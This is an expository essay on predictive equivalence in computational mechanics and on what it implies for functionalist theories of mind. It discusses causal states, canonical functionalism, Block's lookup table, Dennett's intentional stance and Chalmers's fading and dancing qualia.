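# Predictive equivalence and identity of mechanism, substrate and experience

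## What it means for two histories to predict the same future

Two histories of a system are predictively equivalent when they give the same probabilities for everything the system can do next, however different the histories look. The idea comes from the mathematics of automata and random processes, where it is used to find the smallest model that predicts as well as possible. It is also useful in philosophy of mind. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it consists of, so they need an exact way to say when two things do the same. Whether the two things' internal workings, physical material or experience (if they have any) must also match is a separate question.

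Two sealed boxes each have a button marked 0, a button marked 1 and a small display. The display reads "even" if someone has pressed 1 an even number of times since the start, and "odd" otherwise. Pressing 0 never changes the display. One box contains a single two-way switch. The other contains a mechanism with four positions, and every press of either button moves it. Any sequence of presses produces the same readings if entered on both boxes, so they have the same outward behavior despite their different mechanisms. They may or may not be made of the same material, but they are separate objects either way.

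### Histories and causal states

A history is the sequence of inputs and outputs a system has had up to now. The simplest case has no inputs at all, just a process that emits symbols, such as a weather station that writes down "wet" or "dry" each day. Given a history, every possible continuation has some probability, and the whole collection of those probabilities is the distribution over futures. Two histories are predictively equivalent when

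$$P(\text{future} \mid \text{history 1}) = P(\text{future} \mid \text{history 2})$$

for every possible future, of every length. The lengths matter. As Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, point out, two histories can agree about the next ten symbols and part company afterwards. A model that merged them would do just as well over ten symbols, and would be simpler, but it would fail at the harder job of predicting everything.

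The relation sorts all histories into non-overlapping classes called causal states. For a fair coin the past makes no difference, so all histories belong to a single causal state. A process that repeats with period *p* has *p* causal states, one for each phase. Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, use a less obvious example, the Even Process, which emits 0s and 1s at random except that the 1s always come in blocks of even length. After an even number of consecutive 1s (including zero), the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After an odd number, it has to be 1. No fixed number of recent symbols is always enough to predict this process, because if they are all 1s, the full count could be even or odd. The process still has only two causal states. Histories that end in 0 or in 0, 1, 1 belong to one, and histories that end in 0, 1 belong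 to the other.

The epsilon-machine of a process consists of its causal states and the probabilities of moving from each state to each other one while emitting a given symbol. In an epsilon-machine, the current state and the next symbol together determine the next state. If histories *u* and *v* are equivalent, then the symbol *a* has the same probability after both, and so does "*a* and then *F*", for any later course of events *F*. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the probability of *F* once *a* has arrived, so *F* is equally likely after *u* followed by *a* and after *v* followed by *a*. The extended histories are therefore equivalent too, and a predictor that stores only the causal state can update it without the discarded details of the history.

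Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no other way of grouping histories predicts better than the causal states, and that none that predicts equally well needs less memory, measured as the entropy of the states in bits. Any grouping that matches the causal states in both prediction and memory is the same grouping, except perhaps for histories that have probability zero. These theorems cover only predictors that group histories, and machines of other sizes can generate the same process. The proofs also assume that the exact probabilities of sequences of all lengths are available, that symbols and time steps are discrete, and that the statistics do not change over time.

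"Predictive state" would be a safer name than "causal state". Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causal" in what they call an extremely weak sense, a probabilistic version of Hume's idea that a cause is whatever its effect regularly follows. In his notes *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* (2016), Shalizi says more bluntly that the construction selects among courses of events that occur anyway, and does not cover what would happen if somebody forced a particular course.

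James Crutchfield and Karl Young published the construction in 1989. In Crutchfield's account, *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017), it grew out of attempts to recover the dynamics of turbulent fluids from measurements. Those attempts worked only when the modeller happened to pick the right family of equations, and the idea for avoiding that choice came from automata theory. Automata theorists had used a version without probabilities, the Myhill–Nerode construction, since the 1950s. It treats two input strings as equivalent if no continuation leads the automaton to accept one and reject the other. The classes of equivalent strings are then the states of the smallest deterministic automaton that accepts the same strings as the original. Shalizi counts at least six independent inventions of the general scheme. The oldest he knows of is by the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in the 1960s,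 and the most mathematically complete is by the probabilist Frank Knight, in 1975.

### The parity machine

The four-position box is a worked example that Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Canonical Functionalism*, give in full:

| Position | Pressing 0 leads to | Pressing 1 leads to | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | "even" |
| b | a | d | "even" |
| c | d | a | "odd" |
| d | c | b | "odd" |

Positions a and b show the same word, and so do c and d. Pressing 0 moves the box to the other position in its pair. Pressing 1 moves it from a to c or from b to d, and from c or d back to the first pair. So if one copy of the box starts in a and another in b, and both receive the same presses, they are always in the same pair and always show the same word. Positions a and c, however, show different words before anyone presses anything. Merging a with b and c with d gives the two-state box with the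 two-way switch, where 0 leaves the state alone and 1 switches it.

Every press of 0 moves the mechanism between the pair of positions a and c and the pair b and d, and no press of 1 does. The four-position box therefore also keeps track of whether the number of 0s is even or odd. This is a real difference in the mechanism, but the merger discards it because no output depends on it, either now or after any further presses.

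If a second display is wired to the hidden count, all four positions immediately become distinct. The number of states therefore depends on the interface, which is the set of inputs and outputs chosen for the comparison. Kanai and Ma accept this, but they argue that once someone has chosen the interface, the system's own transitions determine which positions belong together, and relabelling the positions cannot change the grouping.

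### From histories to systems

The equation can also compare histories of two different systems if they share an interface, because a distribution over futures is a distribution over sequences of symbols. If the systems take inputs, the comparison is between their outputs, or the probabilities of those outputs, given each possible sequence of future inputs. Two systems are equivalent when, from their starting states, these responses match for every input sequence.

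Kanai and Ma prove that if two deterministic machines have the same complete pattern of response, they have the same structure, state for state and transition for transition, once each is reduced. Reducing a machine means removing the states it cannot reach and merging those that no future input can distinguish. Let *B(w)* be the output after input sequence *w*. A machine that has received *u* has a remaining behaviour, which gives the output *B(uv)* for each further sequence *v*. Two states have the same remaining behaviour exactly when no future input distinguishes them, so each state of the reduced machine corresponds to one remaining behaviour. Because both machines share the same *B*, they have the same set of remaining behaviours and therefore the same reduced states. Kanai and Ma use the theorem to support a thesis about consciousness, canonical functionalism, but the theorem holds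 even if that thesis is false.

Two systems can match even when their present states differ. Two parity boxes of the same make respond in the same way to any sequence of presses from the start, but if one has had one more press of 1, they now show different words. Present states can also match when the systems differ. A parity box that has permanently jammed on "even" is in a state equivalent to that of a painted sign reading "even", although the box, unlike the sign, could once change its word.

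### Three strengths of equivalence

If nobody ever presses 1, the working parity box and the painted sign give exactly the same futures. This is passive equivalence, a match over the futures that actually arise when nobody chooses the inputs. Barnett and Crutchfield give a less trivial example. One of their devices passes each incoming digit on unchanged if the number of 1s since the last 0 is even, and flips it if the number is odd. When the input is the Even Process, the output is a random sequence in which two 1s never appear in a row. But infinitely many other devices turn the same input process into the same output process, so an observer could not work out from the statistics of the two processes what the device would do with some other input.

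Their remedy is to change the comparison. They take the past inputs and outputs together, suppose a particular future input, and compare only the probabilities of future outputs. How likely the input was to occur drops out. When the match holds for every possible sequence of future inputs, the systems are input-output equivalent, as the two parity boxes are. (If a fair coin chose each press, the gap between watching and testing would narrow a good deal, since every finite sequence of presses would turn up sooner or later.)

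*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) extends a state's role to cover what every admissible readout would show after every admissible intervention, under every course of inputs. These readouts can be of internal parts as well as of the display. We can call two states mechanism-level equivalent if their responses are the same in this extended sense. The parity boxes are not equivalent in this sense, because one can read out or flip the hidden count of 0s in the four-position box, and the box with the two-way switch has no corresponding part.

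Kanai and Ma's definition depends on which interventions and readouts count as "admissible". They mean those that belong to the system's own physical organisation, not those an observer reads into it, and for a complicated system it will not always be obvious which those are. If only the buttons and the display count, their definition reduces to input-output equivalence. As long as the buttons and display are among the things compared, mechanism-level equivalence implies input-output equivalence, which implies passive equivalence for systems that face the same stream of inputs. Neither implication holds in reverse.

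A finite sample of behaviour establishes none of the three. For any log of a thousand presses in which the display was always right, some other possible box would have produced the same log and then stuck on "even" at press 1,001. Edward Moore proved a general result of this kind for sequential machines in 1956. For deterministic machines, a finite test would be enough if the tester had a reset button and knew a ceiling on the number of internal states. But that ceiling is a fact about the inside of the box, and no number of presses can reveal it. With random processes, there is the further problem that observed frequencies only approximate probabilities. Kanai and Ma call complete equivalence an idealisation for this reason, and Crutchfield warns that for any given method of reconstructing a machine from data, one can design a sample that misleads it. A philosopher who writes "suppose two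 systems match in every response" is therefore stipulating something that testing could not have established.

### The same in what respect?

Even with the equivalence stipulated, "are they the same?" runs together several questions.

- Do the systems have the same mechanism, meaning the same internal parts acting on one another in the same way? The parity boxes show that input-output equivalence does not guarantee it.
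- Do they have the same substrate, the physical material and processes that realise the mechanism? A two-way switch can be brass or silicon. Kanai and Ma reserve the word "duplication" for copies that reproduce the physical constitution as well as the organisation.
- If there is anything it is like to be them, is it the same kind of experience?
- Is there one subject here, or are there two?

The question about subjects is of a different kind from the others. Philosophers call things qualitatively identical when they are exactly alike, and numerically identical when they are one and the same thing. Two boxes that match down to the last screw are qualitatively identical, but they are still two boxes, so painting one red leaves the other grey. A single box can also be numerically the same on Monday and Tuesday even though its display has changed from "even" to "odd".

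Predictive equivalence is only a kind of similarity. It compares distributions, and any number of separate boxes or histories can have the same distribution. Two histories in one causal state are still two histories with different contents. Saying that they lead to "the same state" is a bit like saying that two cars are the same colour.

The two senses of "same" are easy to confuse when applied to experience. "They had the same headache" can mean that two headaches felt exactly alike or, much more strangely, that there was one headache and one sufferer. A phenomenal perspective is what it is like, if anything, to be a given subject, as had by that subject. Because of the final phrase, two perspectives are the same only if their subjects are numerically identical. One could hold that matching futures guarantee exactly similar experience and still deny that they make two subjects into one.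 A change in the predictions also need not mean a change of subject. Someone who learns a new telephone number will answer certain questions differently from then on, but on most views they are still the same subject.

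## The view that complete future behaviour fixes a mental state

One form of functionalism makes predictive equivalence the test of sameness of mind. On this view, two subjects are in the same mental state if they would respond alike to anything that could happen to them from now on, whatever they are made of and however they reached that state.

This view is a strict version of a more familiar idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes a deliberately simple theory of pain. On this theory, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state and, if no stronger desire prevents it, wincing or moaning. In humans, the firing of certain nerve fibres might play this role. If something else played it in a silicon-based Martian, the Martian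 would also be in pain.

The case for going further and tying mental states to all future behaviour starts with how people learn about minds. We find out that a friend is thirsty, or wrong about the time of a train, from what she says and does, usually without knowing anything about her neurons. Now suppose that two people differed mentally in a way that could never affect anything either of them did or said, even in answer to the cleverest question. The difference would be like the hidden count of 0s in the four-position parity box, if nobody could ever open the box. A functionalist can fairly ask what would make it a difference in their minds.

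Kanai and Ma make a similar point with an elevator controller, which might consist of relays, a microprocessor or a neural network. The state "doors open at floor 3, with a request waiting from floor 7" is defined by what may happen next. The close button may shut the doors, the alarm button may start emergency mode, and the next trip may be upward. If two settings of the controller's memory lead to the same outputs whatever anyone presses, they are the same state for any passenger or technician at the controls. Kanai and Ma suggest that functionalists should treat beliefs and pains in the same way.

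### Canonical functionalism

Their thesis, canonical functionalism, concerns the complete profile of a state. Let $b_x(w)$ be the output that a system gives if it starts in state *x* and receives the input sequence *w*. Let $C(x)$ be whatever matters about consciousness in that state, which may include whether the state is conscious at all, to what degree, and what the experience is like. Canonical functionalists then hold that

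$$\text{if } b_x(w) = b_y(w) \text{ for every } w, \text{ then } C(x) = C(y),$$

even when *x* and *y* are states of different systems. Kanai and Ma put this forward conditionally, as what a functionalist ought to say if consciousness is a functional matter. They do not claim to know which structures are conscious.

Kanai and Ma are partly responding to an old objection to computational theories of mind. An engineer can label the same voltage "1" or "0", and nothing about the voltage determines which label is right. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, with enough freedom in choosing labels, every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. If implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, a rock would have a mind under a suitable labelling. Kanai and Ma's grouping of states avoids this problem because relabelling the states cannot change the grouping.

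*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of consciousness, grants that a system's causal organisation does not depend on an observer, but objects that two systems could share that organisation without sharing the physical process that constitutes consciousness. The objection is fair to the extent that independence from an observer's labels makes a structure a reasonable candidate for what consciousness depends on, but a further argument is needed to show that it is the right one.

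### What the theorem proves

Kanai and Ma base their proposal on the theorem from the previous section, which they call the canonical realization theorem. According to the theorem, if two deterministic systems have the same complete behaviour, their reduced machines are isomorphic, meaning that renaming the states of one turns it into the other. Kanai and Ma call a system's reduced machine, in which indistinguishable states are merged, its canonical functional structure.

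The proof uses the remaining behaviours as the states of a third machine, defined without reference to the internals of either system. On input *i*, this machine moves from the remaining behaviour after *u* to the one after *u* followed by *i*. The next state is always determined, because a remaining behaviour already includes what happens after *i* and any later inputs. Both systems reduce to this machine, so their merged versions match.

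As Kanai and Ma acknowledge, their construction is close to the classical one for automata, but their use of it is new. The theorem implies that two systems with the same complete behaviour share every property that depends only on the merged structure. For example, pressing 1 twice restores the display on both of two parity boxes, but the boxes may differ in weight. The premise about $C$ is supposed to settle whether consciousness is more like the display property or more like weight, and the theorem gives no reason to accept that premise.

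The theorem shows that running the merged structure from its starting state produces the complete behaviour, and that the complete behaviour is enough to construct the merged structure. The premise that consciousness depends only on the canonical functional structure therefore amounts to the strong claim that it depends only on complete input-output behaviour.

Kanai and Ma apply this view to a difficult case, the lookup table. A simple table that pairs each current input with an output would not match a conscious being, because it has no memory. But a table that covered every possible history could have the same merged structure as a brain. A functionalist who accepts the premise cannot deny that this larger table is conscious just because it is a table. Anyone who denies it has to name a further property that the table lacks. Kanai and Ma present this as a consequence of the view and do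 not assert that such tables are conscious.

### Is it behaviourism?

Kanai and Ma deny that their view is behaviourism. They associate behaviourism with what a system actually does, or with a finite set of observed responses, whereas their profile covers what the system would do under every possible continuation. They add that their structure consists of states and transitions and is more than a catalogue of outward behaviour.

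This separates them from crude behaviourism, but the logical behaviourists already included what people would do. In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) describes them as holding that all talk of mental events can be translated into talk about "actual or potential overt behavior". In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block instead distinguishes behaviourism from functionalism by whether internal states are required. For a behaviourist, he writes, a system desires something if the right set of statements of the form "it will emit this output given that input" is true of it, and the set may be infinite. A functionalist also requires internal states that stand in the right causal relations to one another. By this test, canonical functionalism is a form of behaviourism, since its states add nothing to the set of statements.

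In Block's example, a Coke machine charges a dime for a Coke. In state S1, a nickel produces nothing and moves the machine to S2, while a dime produces a Coke. In S2, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to S1. Machine functionalism, the simplest functionalist theory, holds that mental states are states in a vastly larger table of this kind. Canonical functionalists also count two states here, because S1 and S2 respond differently to the next nickel. The two theories disagree only when a machine has more states than its behaviour requires. For example, the table for the four-position parity box lists a and b separately, while Kanai and Ma merge them. A month after the thesis appeared, Kanai and Ma themselves called the construction "analogous to a behavioral criterion" and began adding internal mechanisms to it.

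Kanai and Ma's view still differs from logical behaviourism in one way. Logical behaviourists wanted to translate mental statements one at a time, so that "Amelia is thirsty" became something like "if someone offers Amelia water, she will tend to drink it". Kanai and Ma's profile belongs to the subject's whole state, including all her beliefs, desires and sensations. This gives them an extra reply to a famous objection.

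### The super-spartans

Putnam imagines a community of "super-spartans", adults who have trained themselves to suppress all involuntary signs of pain, such as wincing, screaming and sweating. They may admit to being in agony, but in pleasant, well-modulated voices. They feel and dislike pain as much as anyone else does, but hide it for what they regard as important ideological reasons. A behaviourist might reply that their children still cry, so Putnam supposes that after millions of years the children are born speaking the language and sharing the ideology. In his final version, the "X-world", people suppress even talk of pain and pretend not to know the word. An X-worlder may think that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family, but he says nothing.

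If the story is coherent, then "he is in pain" does not by itself entail anything about behaviour, not even about what he would normally do. Putnam argues that this is because pains cause behaviour, and a cause is not a construction out of its effects. He compares pain to polio. After the discovery of the virus, doctors said some patients with all the symptoms had never had the disease.

A behaviourist could object that nobody could ever test whether X-worlders feel pain. Putnam answers by imagining that human brains emit "V-waves", which a simple scheme decodes into the person's unspoken thoughts, and that the same scheme works on X-worlders. Their decoded thoughts would be good but not conclusive evidence of pain. Putnam describes a second kind of wave that might overturn this evidence, because it decodes into gloating about how well the V-waves have fooled the Earth people.

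Functionalists usually reply that pain causes wincing only if no stronger desire gets in the way, a condition already included in the simple theory of pain, and that super-spartans have such a desire. They make this exact by writing down a psychological theory and replacing its mental words with variables, a method David Lewis developed from Frank Ramsey's work. In Block's toy theory, skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and an "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Being in pain then means being in a state that is caused by skin damage and causes both an "ouch" and another state, which causes a wrinkled brow. The theory can accommodate a super-spartan if it also includes a resolve to show nothing, which blocks the "ouch" and the wrinkling.

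A functionalist who answers Putnam in this way gives up the claim that input-output behaviour is enough to fix a mental state. The definition requires several internal states that act on one another, so a subject who made all the right responses without having those states would not satisfy it. The definition does not specify what the internal states consist of, and it still describes injuries and noises in physical terms; Block says that functionalists "tack down" mental states only at the periphery.

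Canonical functionalists can try to avoid the concession. Putnam imagines converting a super-spartan to our way of life, after which the man winces like anyone else and reports that his earlier pains were just as intense. A complete profile includes what a subject would do after any such conversion. If converted on Wednesday, a super-spartan who was in agony on Tuesday would talk about it, unlike one who had felt nothing, so their profiles differ even if neither is ever converted. Putnam complains that a behaviourist would have to rest a whole species' claim to feel pain on one convert who might never have lived. This complaint doesn't apply here, because a profile of what would happen doesn't require an actual convert. It also doesn't matter that pain alone entails no behaviour, because the profile belongs to the whole state, including the super-spartan's ideology.

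The reply fails for subjects who would never reveal their pain. Suppose that no argument, drug or injury could make an X-worlder show pain or admit to it later. (Putnam does not go this far, and his X-worlders sound close to giving in.) An X-worlder in agony and a comfortable one could then have the same profile, and a canonical functionalist would have to say that they are in the same mental state. The functionalist could count V-waves as outputs, which Kanai and Ma's framework allows because it leaves the choice of interface to the theory of consciousness. But if decoded thoughts count as behaviour, the claim that behaviour fixes the mind loses most of its content. The functionalist could instead deny that the case is possible, arguing that a state that cannot affect conduct does not play the role of pain. This position is consistent, but it will persuade few people who are not already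 functionalists.

### Dennett and the price of a prediction

Daniel Dennett also starts from prediction, but he claims that to be a believer is simply to be a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from what he calls the intentional stance. From this stance, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. In *True Believers* (1981), later a chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett distinguishes this strategy from two others. From the physical stance, one predicts what a thing will do from its physical constitution and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery.

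One objection is that everything would then count as a believer. We could say that a lectern stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett replies that this attribution yields no prediction we did not already have, whereas attributing beliefs and desires to people lets us predict far more. In one of his examples, someone overhears Mrs. Gardner learn on the telephone that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and ask him to pick up some wine. The eavesdropper predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. To make the same prediction, a Martian who knew all of physics but thought only in terms of particles would have to calculate a huge number of interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away.

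Dennett holds that beliefs are more than an aid for weaker minds, despite the Martian's success. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, countless other movements of fingers and vocal cords would have had the same effect on the market, and a Martian who did not see this would be missing something real. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective matter.

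In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit list, even if no one has found that description. His example is a frame of ten rows of ninety dots, in which blocks of ten black columns alternate with blocks of ten white ones, with random errors added. Sending the frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, ten white, and so on, with these exceptions" takes far fewer if there are few exceptions, but no fewer once there are enough to obscure the stripes.

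Dennett's larger example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. One rule about neighbouring cells determines everything that happens next. One could in principle build a computer inside this grid and program it to play chess. One could then predict its next move by computing a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or by asking what a good player would do in its position. The second method can fail, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine, but it takes vastly less work. He thinks that attributing beliefs to people reduces the work of predicting them on a similar scale.

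This ties belief to compression, and so to observers. Dennett accepts a "loose but unbreakable link to observers or perspectives", since a pattern is something that a possible observer could pick out and use. Kanai and Ma's merged structure has no such link. Suppose a separate coin toss fixed a machine's output for each possible input sequence. The machine would still have a canonical functional structure, but with probability one it would have no states to merge and no shorter description, so Dennett would have no pattern to call a belief. Conversely, two chess programs that play differently in only one obscure position have different canonical structures, yet anyone predicting their play would credit both with the same aims.

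The two approaches also differ over errors and uniqueness. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who interpret the same woman, Ella, differently. Both predict her well over the long run and treat their misses as noise, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. Dennett argues that even if she does, Brown need not have had the truer account of her beliefs, and there may be no deeper fact to settle it. He also describes two people who agree exactly about what an artifact will do but disagree about which program it is running, because they disagree about which of its outputs are mistakes. He thinks there is no answer to which program it is really running. Kanai and Ma's construction does give a unique machine, but only by treating every error as part of the profile, just like the right answers. If believing something includes being able to get it wrong, the merged structure alone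 is not enough to determine what a system believes.

Dennett's view also supports the claim that systems with the same behaviour have the same mental states, at least for beliefs and desires. If two systems match in every response and live in the same surroundings, any attribution of beliefs that predicts one will predict the other equally well. But his criterion is for beliefs and desires, and a further argument would be needed to connect it to what experience is like.

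Dennett thinks that the demands of complex behaviour place a "severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer". He grants a thermostat half a dozen beliefs, but they are so thin that the same device could regulate the water in a tank. If it also had eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, its insides would have to be far more complicated. Small increases in what a system can do tend to multiply the complexity of its design, so a finite brain that copes with a whole human life must use some very economical method of representation. But this constraint is only on what could produce the behaviour in practice, and Dennett leaves it to empirical research to discover whether anything in the brain corresponds to individual beliefs.

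## The view that internal causal organisation also matters

Many functionalists think two systems could respond identically to every input and still differ mentally, because the systems produce their responses in different ways. On this view, mental states depend on how a system's parts act on one another, which a description of its inputs and outputs leaves out. The parts themselves can be neurons or silicon chips.

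### Block's lookup table

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argues for a view of this kind by describing a machine that replies sensibly to everything but does not think. He uses it against the claim that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being clever. He states the claim in terms of capacities to make it harder to refute, since a paralysed person and someone feigning stupidity both have the capacity to reply sensibly. An actor can pretend to be in pain, but it seems that nothing could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

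Only finitely many different conversations can be typed in an hour. Block imagines a large team that lists every one in which the second speaker's contributions are sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team writes what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types sentence A, a machine searches the list for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. In a simpler version, the team chooses one reply to each possible remark and stores the conversations as a branching tree, so the machine only has to track its position in the tree.

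Block says that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. But his case doesn't depend on the programmers. He thinks the machine would be just as stupid if its tapes had come about by cosmic accident, because its processing is so elementary. Block admits that he cannot say how rich processing has to be to count as thought. He can still deny that this machine thinks, just as someone can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without having a better one.

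He also denies that intelligent beings must all work the way humans do. If Martians conversed, traded and wrote journal articles as we do, it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent because their psychological mechanisms differed from ours. His argument rules out only one of many ways of producing behaviour.

Canonical functionalists cannot draw this distinction, because a complete table has the same reduced machine as anyone who would give the same replies. However, Block's conclusion is about thought, and showing that experience also depends on how a system produces its behaviour would require a further argument.

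The obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Suppose that a conversation consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), that there are 50,000 possible tokens, and that the table has an entry for every history of 100 tokens. It then needs

$$50{,}000^{100} = (5 \times 10^4)^{100} \approx 8 \times 10^{469}$$

entries, or about $10^{470}$. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Yet a single history of this length fits into about 1,560 bits, less than 200 bytes. The table is so large because it treats every history separately, while a system that works out its replies can use the same machinery for all of them. Block's own rough estimate, for a hundred sentences of twenty words, is $10^{1500}$ conversations.

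Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is. He argues that how much information fits into a given space is a matter of physics, not psychology, and that the tapes might fit into a human head if matter were infinitely divisible. He gives a similar answer to the objection that his table works only up to a fixed length of conversation, pointing out that people have a limit too because they die.

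Dennett urged Block to define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion in the resources required. A behaviourist could use this definition to exclude the table, but Block points out that it constrains internal processing and so concedes his main point. He adds that human brains may only postpone such an explosion for long enough, in which case a definition that required avoiding it altogether would exclude people as well.

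The size of the table does matter in practice. Anyone who has a long and varied conversation with something can be sure it isn't using a complete table. Good conversation is therefore still evidence of richer processing, but the behaviourist needed behaviour to be more than evidence.

### Adding the inside to the comparison

In their June 2026 revision, Kanai and Ma add internal interventions and readouts to the comparison, which lets functionalists agree with Block without saying that neurons are special. They write $do(y=1)$ for an intervention that forces part *y* to 1, whatever would otherwise have set it. Two systems match if their states, inputs, interventions and readouts can be paired so that corresponding interventions always have corresponding effects.

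Their toy example has two internal variables, *x* and *y*, which are each 0 or 1. At each step it receives an input *u*, also 0 or 1, and updates both variables at once:

$$x' = y, \qquad y' = x \oplus u$$

⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which gives 1 if its two arguments differ and 0 otherwise. The output is *x*. An input therefore affects the output two steps later, and the system in effect keeps separate parity counts for the inputs at even-numbered and odd-numbered steps. If both variables start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0, the outputs, including the initial one, are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1.

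Kanai and Ma consider four devices that might reproduce this behaviour.

| Device | Matches on one recorded run | Matches for every input sequence | Matches under internal interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent registers | yes | yes | yes |
| Unfolded circuit | yes | yes, up to a fixed length | no |
| Boundary table | yes | yes, if complete | no |
| Trace player | yes | no | no |

The recurrent device has one memory cell for *x* and one for *y*, and overwrites both at every step. Forcing *y* to 0 after the first input of the run above makes every later output 0, as the equations predict.

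The trace player stores the outputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and displays them in order. An ordinary change of input is enough to reveal this. If the first input is 0 instead of 1, the outputs should all be 0, but the player still shows a 1 at the third position.

The boundary table stores the right output for every input history. It needs 2,097,151 entries to replace two memory cells for histories of up to twenty inputs. Within that range, no choice of inputs can distinguish the table from the recurrent device, but the intervention $do(x=0)$ can. If someone forces *x* to 0 just as the first 1 is about to appear in the run above, the recurrent device's second 1 disappears as well, because it depended on the first. The table has no part that corresponds to *x*. The nearest equivalent is to overwrite the entry it is about to display, but the second 1 still appears because it comes from a separate entry.

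The unfolded circuit is harder to distinguish from the recurrent device. It has a new pair of components for every time step, and signals only pass forwards, from each pair to the next. Critics of theories that tie consciousness to feedback use circuits of this kind because they can match the behaviour of systems with feedback. Forcing *y* to a value at a single step has the same effect in both systems, but holding it there can have different effects. If both variables start at 0 and all the inputs are 0, holding the recurrent device's *y* cell at 1 gives the outputs 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. Holding the circuit's first *y* component at 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, because later steps use other components. Getting the same outputs as the recurrent device would require holding all of the circuit's *y* components at 1.

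Kanai and Ma's claim that no input-output test can tell the circuit from the recurrent device holds only up to the length for which the circuit was built, after which it runs out of components. More importantly, their definition doesn't settle whether the difference between the two matters to consciousness. Theories that require a lasting feedback loop imply that it does, and other theories may not. Kanai and Ma also prove that if consciousness depends only on a system's own causal organisation, then systems with the same organisation are alike in consciousness, but they acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. The premise that consciousness depends only on causal organisation needs separate support.

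### Fading and dancing qualia

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that two systems with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough level of detail, have exactly similar experiences. ("Qualia" are the properties of experience, such as the way red looks.) He calls this the principle of organisational invariance. He defines a system's functional organisation by its components, the states each can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. For the brain, he takes the level of individual neurons to be fine enough.

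In the first argument, Chalmers supposes that the principle is false because a silicon system, Robot, could have the same organisation as he does but no experience. Surgeons could turn Chalmers into Robot by replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that do the same local job. Every intermediate system would have the same organisation and so behave in the same way. Since Chalmers has experience and Robot has none, experience would have to either vanish suddenly or fade during the replacement.

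If experience vanished suddenly, swapping a single neuron for a chip and back again could switch a whole field of experience off and on. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because no known fundamental law contains such a jump. If experience faded instead, someone halfway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would have only faint experiences. At a basketball game, Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees a pale pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a very mild twinge. Joe reasons as well as Chalmers does, but he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that Robot probably has experiences.

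The philosopher John Searle suggested that a patient in Joe's position might know the truth and be unable to express it. The patient would want to cry out that he was going blind, but would hear his own voice say "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers answers that nothing in the brain could correspond to this new belief, because the remaining neurons do exactly what they did before and the chips do exactly what the neurons they replaced did. He distinguishes Joe from blind patients who insist that they can see, because their ability to form beliefs is impaired and Joe's is not.

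This first argument allows that Robot might see blue where Chalmers sees red, because a gradual change from red to blue wouldn't make anyone in between badly mistaken. The second argument is meant to rule this out. If the replacement goes in ten equal stages, at least one stage must make a noticeable difference, since ten unnoticeable changes wouldn't add up to the difference between red and blue. Chalmers imagines installing the silicon circuit from that stage as a backup beside the neurons it would replace, with a switch to change between the two. Flipping the switch back and forth would make the colour of an apple "dance" between red and some noticeably different colour. But the person's organisation would stay the same, so he would not remark on the change or even pause. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that someone paying full attention could miss such a change.

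Chalmers accepts that his argument doesn't rule out differences too slight to notice, or changes at the unattended edge of vision. It also leaves open whether experience depends on the speed of the system or on its distant past. He claims only that the laws of nature rule out fading and dancing qualia, which may still be logically possible.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, objects that if exactly the same thing reaches the front of the brain before and after the switch, it isn't absurd for introspection to miss a real change. This seems right, because keeping the organisation the same guarantees that the subject will report nothing unusual, whether or not the experience changes. Chalmers thinks that if someone really performed the experiment, the subject's report would be hard to dispute as evidence. But everyone can predict that report in advance,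 including people who think the experience would change, so it wouldn't favour either side. That leaves Chalmers with the general assumption that rational, attentive people can notice large changes in their own experience. This is reasonable in ordinary life, but a sceptic about silicon has no particular reason to extend it to people with silicon in their brains.

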